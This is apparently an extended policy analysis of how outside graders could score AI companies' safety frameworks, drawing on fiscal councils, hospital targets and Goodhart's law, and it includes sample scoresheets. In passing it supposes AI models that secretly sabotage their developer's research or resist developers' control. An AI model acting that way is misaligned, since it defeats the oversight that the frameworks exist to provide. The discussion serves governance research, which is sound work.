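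Companies have also responded by giving graders more information. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement, reports that five leading companies answered its survey and calls this a win for transparency. The experts still found that the companies' practices lagged well behind their promises.

Criticism of a specific passage or judgment can lead to changes faster than a grade can. Anthropic clarified its threshold for AI research within about two months after readers pointed out that it was ambiguous. METR's review may also have influenced Anthropic's November 2026 decision to declare the threshold met, but the company based that decision on models it expected to build.

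Companies have mostly not acted on the institute's more demanding requests so far. The institute wants Anthropic to restore its pause commitment and OpenAI's leadership to give up its power to overrule the company's safety advisers. It also asks nearly every developer that has a framework to set thresholds that outsiders can measure. Publishing a policy is easy for a company, but any of these changes could one day delay a product.

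### The missing model card for Grok 4

xAI is the clearest case of a company ignoring its own promise. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a model card, although its draft framework had committed it to sharing test results. Researchers at competing companies criticised the release publicly within days. On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card along with the final version of its framework.

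The criticism may have sped up the model card, but the card came too late to inform anyone deciding whether to use Grok 4 at launch. The new documents also did not lead to an obvious change in practice. A year later, the Future of Life Institute reported that xAI had published no test results on AI research abilities and had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. A grader who counted only documents would have recorded that xAI broke its promise in July and repaired it in August.

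### How the two kinds of evidence compare

| | Fiscal councils | AI evaluations and grades |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 15 to 27 countries, with up to about 330 yearly forecasts in a single test | 179 significant-risk findings in the Belfer study, and nine companies in the latest index |
| Length of record | More than a decade of comparable forecasts | About three and a half years of findings, and less than two years of index grades |
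| Outcome | The actual deficit, usually known within a year or two | Public responses and expert grades |
| Comparison | Countries and years without a council | None |

The fiscal studies are far from conclusive, but they have one great advantage, which is that anyone can compare a government's deficit forecast with the result once the year ends. Even the tricks tend to come to light eventually. Alves and colleagues recount that Greece first reported a 2009 deficit of 3.7 percent of national output, and that by November 2010 the figure had risen to 15.4 percent.

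AI developers rarely make promises that are this easy to check. Stelling and colleagues found that vague commitments make it hard to tell whether a company has kept them. No one can calculate how far a company is from a promise to keep risks "acceptable" in the way that Beetsma and colleagues measured how far a government was from its limit. More years of grading won't solve this unless companies make more precise promises.

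The lack of a comparison group will also be hard to fix, because graders cover nearly all the leading developers at once. If every company improves, the cause could be the grades, new laws or a frightening accident at one of them.

### What would prove that grading lowers risk?

A convincing test of whether scores change companies' safety practices would need an outcome that a company can't improve by rewriting its framework, such as the share of attacks that get past its safeguards. If a company's framework score rose from 50 to 70 percent but outside testers still got past its filters in 20 percent of attempts, the scoring would have improved the framework but not the filters.

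The test would also need a fair comparison. Evaluators could report 180 serious flaws to developers in private, then pick half of them at random and announce after 30 days which companies had not fixed them, without publishing details that would help an attacker. After 90 days, testers who didn't know which flaws had been announced would retest all 180. If companies had fixed 54 of the 90 announced flaws and 36 of the other 90, publicity would have raised the share fixed from 40 to 60 percent. A difference that large would be unlikely to arise by chance alone in samples of this size.

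In practice the result would be less certain, because one repair might fix several flaws at once. Companies might also hurry to fix everything because they feared being named, which would make publicity look less effective than it was. We would still learn more about whether publicity causes companies to fix flaws from such a trial than from another ten editions of an index.

Evaluators would then have to check whether companies had just shifted effort toward what is graded. New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery in the early 1990s, and in 2003 the economist David Dranove and three colleagues compared patients there with patients in other states. They found that surgeons and hospitals had responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, whose health suffered as a result. An AI developer could do something similar by strengthening its filters against the attacks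 that graders use and neglecting the rest. Testers could catch this by also measuring some types of attack that don't count toward the published grade.

All of this would show that grading improves safeguards, but not that it prevents catastrophes. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and grading cuts that to 0.5 percent. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 20 years would be about 82 percent without grading and 90 percent with it. Because that outcome is likely either way, it would be very weak evidence that grading had worked.

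## Can one rulebook score safety frameworks when risk has no unit like money?

Scorers can use one rulebook to compare what AI developers promise and whether they keep those promises, but they can't add up risks the way CBO adds up dollars. Although a billion dollars saved on farm subsidies pays for a billion spent on roads, a good filter against biological weapons doesn't make up for a model that secretly sabotages its developer's research.

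### Where the comparison with budgets fails

The lack of a common unit is the most serious problem. Developers mostly describe risk in words. In its August 2026 risk report, for example, Anthropic called severe, widespread misalignment that it has missed "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from it "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One reader might take these phrases to mean a 5 percent chance of misalignment and a 60 percent chance of preventing the harm, which leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. Another might read them as 1 percent and 70 percent, which leaves 0.3 percent. Both readings fit the words, but the first implies nearly seven times as much risk.

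Without a common unit, a scorer can't set a single limit on total risk, as the Senate does for deficits, or let a developer offset a new danger by reducing another. It can still score each risk separately.

CBO can also compare its forecasts with what happened. A scorer of catastrophic risk mostly can't, because several years without a catastrophe are likely whether or not the safeguards work. It would mostly be limited to checking forecasts with visible outcomes, such as whether a developer delivered what it promised. For example, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the company's statement that it had "moderate confidence" of beating its bug bounty at finding holes in its filters. If developers gave percentages instead, a scorer could take 20 goals rated at 60 percent and check whether about 12 succeeded. Developers could still look well calibrated by choosing easy goals,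 so the scorer would have to judge difficulty too.

CBO works for one legislature, which can order agencies to hand over data and make its committees follow the same rules. AI developers are rivals with trade secrets. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, it found some of Anthropic's redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered. Zinner points out that the withheld evidence included forecasts for future models, and Anthropic relied on its expectations of future models when it declared its research threshold met. Reading CBO's confidential tax data wouldn't help anyone increase the deficit, but a competitor might speed up its own research by reading Anthropic's evidence. Publishing the evidence for a score could therefore increase the risk.

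A scorer with private access can apply the same rules to every developer, even though trade secrets make scoring harder and limit what the public can check. Similarly, Anthropic says in its current policy that the best approach is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

Frequent revisions add to a scorer's work but don't prevent scoring. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual grade would have covered just one. But CBO scores bills throughout the year, and a scorer could likewise regrade a framework whenever the developer changed it. If twelve developers each made four revisions a year, the scorer would need to produce 48 new scores. That is a small fraction of CBO's yearly output, though few non-profits have nearly as many staff.

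### What should the score measure?

Suppose a developer makes ten promises. Nine are about paperwork, such as publishing a yearly summary, and wouldn't lower risk. The tenth, to withhold dangerous models, would halve the risk if kept. Outsiders can check only the first nine. The developer is 95 percent likely to keep each of those and 20 percent likely to keep the tenth.

| Unit | Result | What it hides |
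|---|---|---|
| Share of promises that outsiders can check | 90% | The only promise that matters is the one they can't check |
| Average probability that the developer keeps a promise | 87.5% | The promises it will probably keep do nothing |
| Expected reduction in risk | 10% | The claim that the tenth promise would halve the risk may be a guess |
| Letter grade | Depends on the grader | Which of these the grader had in mind, and how sure the grader was |

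The expected reduction in risk is closest to what people want to know, but it has the weakest evidence behind it. Hospital regulators have a similar problem. *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, an article in the medical journal BMJ, describes a few good measures, such as waiting times, as "dials". It describes a larger group of imperfect measures, such as death rates, as "tin openers", which can raise false alarms or miss real problems. An even larger group of things that matter has no usable data.

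An AI safety scorer can use the publication date of a risk report as it stands. The share of attacks that get past a filter needs more investigation, because a low figure may mean only that the testers were weak. There is very little usable data on how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe.

A scorer can avoid some false precision by separating how much an action would matter from how likely it is to happen. It could rate importance in broad bands, such as 20, 50 or 100 points, and estimate likelihood as a percentage. The bands would still be a matter of judgment, but readers who disagreed could substitute their own and recalculate. If the public wants letter grades, the scorer can convert the final score to a grade and publish the numbers beside it.

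### How a good average can hide a missing safeguard

Stelling and colleagues give equal weight to four dimensions of a framework. Suppose a framework matched the best practice they found in three of the four but promised no mitigations, which fall under risk treatment:

| | Best practice of all twelve companies | The same, without mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 75% |
| Risk identification | 47% | 47% |
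| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 0% |
| Average | 54% | 40% |

A framework that did nothing to lower the risk would score 40 percent, while the best real one, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent. Points for committees and audits would more than make up for the missing safeguards.

Changing the weights doesn't help much. If risk treatment counted for 40 percent of the total and the other dimensions for 20 percent each, this framework would still score 32 percent. Risk treatment would have to count for more than 80 percent to bring the score below 10 percent.

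A geometric mean, which multiplies the four marks and takes the fourth root, would give the framework 0. If the developer then added one passing sentence about mitigations, worth 10 percent on risk treatment, the score would jump to 34 percent.

A cap is harder to exploit. If the overall score can't exceed the score for risk treatment, the framework without mitigations gets 0, and the one with a passing mention gets 10. Seven of the twelve real frameworks would keep their scores, and four would lose between one and three points. xAI's would fall from 16 percent to 5 percent.

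The cap should apply to each risk separately. Otherwise, a developer could earn its marks with filters against weapons without promising any way to control a model that resists its developers. Stelling and colleagues found that companies typically describe open research directions for loss of control instead of mitigations.

### A scoresheet for one promise

The scoresheet below is an illustration that combines the rules for deferral, triggers and baselines. No grader uses it, and another scorer could reasonably choose different percentages. It starts with the points an action would deserve if it were certain to happen, then multiplies them by the percentage that remains after discounting for each doubt.

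In its current policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or will soon have, a model past its threshold for automated AI research and is clearly ahead of its competitors. The delay would last until Anthropic had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or no longer believed it had a significant lead.

| Question | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| What would the action be worth if it were certain? | 100 points | A halt to development and deployment is the strongest step a developer can take |
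| Deferral: is the action ready? | 100% | Anthropic doesn't need to invent anything before it can stop |
| Baseline: in what share of dangerous situations does the promise apply? | 25% | It applies only when Anthropic is clearly ahead |
| Trigger: would it trip if the danger were real? | 80% | Some dangers don't depend on automated research |
| Trigger: could outsiders tell? | 20% | They would have to know about unreleased models at several companies |
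| Trigger: would the action follow? | 50% | Anthropic "will delay", but it also judges the argument and its own lead |
| Score | 2 points | 100 × 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.5 |

A grader who checked only whether the policy contains a promise to delay would have given it a much higher score. But the score of 2 is also very rough. If the promise applied in 10 to 50 percent of dangerous situations, and outsiders had a 10 to 40 percent chance of telling, the score could range from 0.4 to 8. The scorer should publish that range with the score.

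The scoresheet is more useful for comparing wordings. The first row is the current promise, and the others change one or two things about it:

| Wording | Ready | Applies | Trips | Outsiders can tell | Action follows | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | 100% | 25% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 2 |
| "May delay" instead of "will delay" | 100% | 25% | 80% | 20% | 25% | 1 |
| Will set up a procedure for delaying by June 2027 | 25% | 25% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 0.5 |
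| An outside panel judges Anthropic's lead and its safety argument | 100% | 25% | 80% | 60% | 70% | 8.4 |
| No condition about competitors | 100% | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30% | 12 |
| No condition about competitors, and an outside panel | 100% | 100% | 80% | 70% | 50% | 28 |

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a promise to pause without the condition about competitors. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused under it, so the table assigns only a 30 percent chance that Anthropic would act on that wording. The older wording still scores six times as high as the current text because it applies in four times as many situations and outsiders can more easily tell when it applies.

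Anthropic would dispute the 100 points, because it argues that pausing alone while competitors continue could make the world less safe. Suppose a pause is worth 100 points when Anthropic is clearly ahead, which is a quarter of the time, and 15 points otherwise. The average value falls to about 36 points, and the promise without the condition scores 4.4 instead of 12. If pausing alone did more than about 11 points of harm when Anthropic wasn't clearly ahead, the current text would score higher. The choice between the two wordings therefore depends largely on whether pausing alone does good or harm, which can't be determined from the scoresheet.

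Some clauses weaken other promises, and the scorer has to deduct points for them. For example, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's promise to withhold a dangerous model is worth 60 points without that clause. If OpenAI has a 40 percent chance of using the clause, and using it would halve the protection, the promise is worth 48 points.

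### Goodhart's law

Once developers know how the scoresheet works, some will write their frameworks to score well. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts how Marilyn Strathern later generalised this into the familiar form of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

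*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, gives a stronger, formal version. If a measure leaves out something that matters, pressure to raise the measure can lead people to give up any amount of what it omits for a tiny gain in the measure. Suppose a developer could raise its framework score by one point by moving ten engineers from testing safeguards to writing policy. A developer that cared only about the score would move them, however much the safeguards suffered. Real developers care about other things too, and today's grades put little pressure on them.

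David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted these failures into four kinds in 2018. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) cites their work in a short review of research on gaming. All four kinds could affect a score for safety frameworks:

| Kind | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing the highest score also selects for luck | The top developer may owe its place partly to a generous grader |
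| Extremal | A link that holds for ordinary scores breaks at very high ones | Going from 20 to 50 percent may add safeguards, while going from 90 to 100 adds only paperwork |
| Causal | The score and the goal go together, but raising one doesn't raise the other | Careful companies may appoint risk officers, but appointing one doesn't make a company careful |
| Adversarial | Someone exploits the measure for their own ends | A developer removes a threshold that its model has crossed |

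Something like the last example may have happened at xAI. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests exceeded them. Stelling and colleagues note that the final framework, published six weeks after the model, omitted those thresholds. xAI may have had other reasons for removing them, but a grader who read only the final text would not have known that Grok 4 had exceeded them.

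In the early 2000s, the government gave English hospitals and ambulance services between zero and three stars, based largely on a few key targets. Chief executives of organisations with no stars risked losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, call this system "targets with an element of terror". They argue that it rested on the assumptions that the performance it measured could stand for the whole, and that problems of measurement and gaming didn't matter.

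One target was for ambulances to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Reported response times improved, but inspectors found that about a third of ambulance services had "corrected" times to bring them under the limit.

When managers can game a target, a report that they met it can mean several things. The service may be good throughout, or good only where someone measures it. Managers may have met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and hidden the fact. A high score for a safety framework would be just as ambiguous without some way to check what produced it.

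### How a developer's lawyer would attack the scoresheet

The easiest way to inflate a score is to split one promise into several. For example, a developer could split a promise to delay, worth 12 points, into separate promises to delay training, internal use and public release. If each earned 12 points, the developer would triple its credit without changing its plans. The scorer can prevent this by capping each risk at 100 points and scoring all the promises about that risk together. Three promises that achieve no more than the original would then still earn 12 points in total.

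The drawback is that someone has to draw up the list of risks, and a fixed list leaves out dangers nobody has thought of. Companies already neglect such dangers. Stelling and colleagues gave every framework between 0 and 10 percent for its process for finding new kinds of risk. A scorer could reserve some points for that process, but would have to judge it without knowing what there is to find.

Another tactic is to promise what the developer already does. Anthropic, for example, promises in its policy to "maintain or improve on" its existing ASL-3 protections. Such a promise has some value because it makes the company less likely to drop the protections. Suppose a safeguard is worth 60 points, and the developer has a 20 percent chance of dropping it without a promise but only a 5 percent chance with one. The promise then adds 15 percent of 60, or 9 points.

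The scorer could credit the safeguard in the overall grade and list the 9 points separately as the effect of the promise. This stops the developer from presenting old safeguards as new progress. It also requires the scorer to guess what the developer would have done without the promise, as CBO does when it projects spending without a bill. The overall grade should stay at the top of the page. If the separate figure attracted too much attention, developers might hold back improvements until they could announce them as promises.

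Writing to the rubric is harder to stop, because advice that helps companies improve also helps them game the score. Stelling and colleagues published suggestions for improving every company's mark on every criterion. A cynical company can paste these into its framework without fixing the real gaps. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues is harder to copy from because it contains no sample commitments, but they list this as a limitation, since companies may not know how to act on a bad grade.

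One remedy is to keep developers from knowing exactly what will count. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker with two tasks who alone knows which is easier. A worker who knows how the boss will reward each task has an incentive to concentrate on the easy one. Uncertainty about the rewards encourages the worker to attend to both, but it also exposes a worker who dislikes risk to more of it. In some conditions, keeping the rewards uncertain still works better. The result comes from a mathematical model, and a large developer may worry less about an uncertain grade than a worker does about uncertain pay.

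*Targets, inspections, and transparency*, another article about the English health service, makes a similar case for adding some randomness to assessments. It compares this to an exam whose questions students haven't seen, and notes that Jeremy Bentham argued for combining randomness with inspection nearly 200 years ago.

A scorer could do this without secret rules. Suppose it publishes a list of 60 safety practices but has time to check only 20 thoroughly. If it announces the 20 in advance, a developer can follow just those and score 100 percent while ignoring two-thirds of the list. If the scorer instead draws the 20 by public lottery after developers have submitted their evidence, a developer that follows only 20 practices can expect to score about 33 percent.

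The drawback is a less predictable score. A developer that follows 40 of the 60 practices would expect 67 percent, but the random draw would typically move its score about 9 points up or down. A developer could fairly object to paying a fine because of chance. The lottery therefore suits published grades better than penalties, and every developer should face the same draw. Grades from different years would also be harder to compare, because a five-point rise could easily be chance.

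Some developers have two frameworks, so a developer's lawyer could also put the same promise in both and ask for credit twice. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices align with new laws. It kept its Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic has a similar pair.

The scorer should credit each promise only once, and give it more credit if breaking it carries a penalty. For example, it might assume a 70 percent chance that the promised action happens if the promise is enforceable, and 50 percent if it is voluntary. This takes more reading and some legal judgment, because a promise that looks enforceable may have an exception in the other document.

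The most serious tactic is to move risk to models the framework doesn't cover. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it released to the public by a given date. But they must cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model's risks from misalignment or automated research "significantly exceed" those of models in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any model Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A developer with the same rule could have a person approve each experiment and argue that the research wasn't fully autonomous. It could also use an old model on ten times as many tasks without adding a new model to the report.

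Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than the models it has already analysed. If it takes three months to make that determination, the public may wait four months for the analysis. A scorer could instead count the 30 days from when staff first use the model, which would give the developer less reason to delay but force it to publish before it had finished its tests.

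A better countermeasure is to require developers to list every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, released or not, and say how much internal work each one does. Outsiders with access to the company's systems could check the list. Amodei wants the law to provide for embedded evaluators of this kind, along with risk assessments, audits and limits on the pace of AI development.

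Listing unreleased models in the inventory would show competitors how far ahead a company is, so the scorer might have to publish only totals. A fixed limit on computing power would also encourage developers to train models just below it, as exact limits on leases encourage federal agencies to stay just under them. The scorer would need the power to add a smaller model to the inventory if it proved unusually capable, but that would make it harder for developers to know in advance which models the rules cover.
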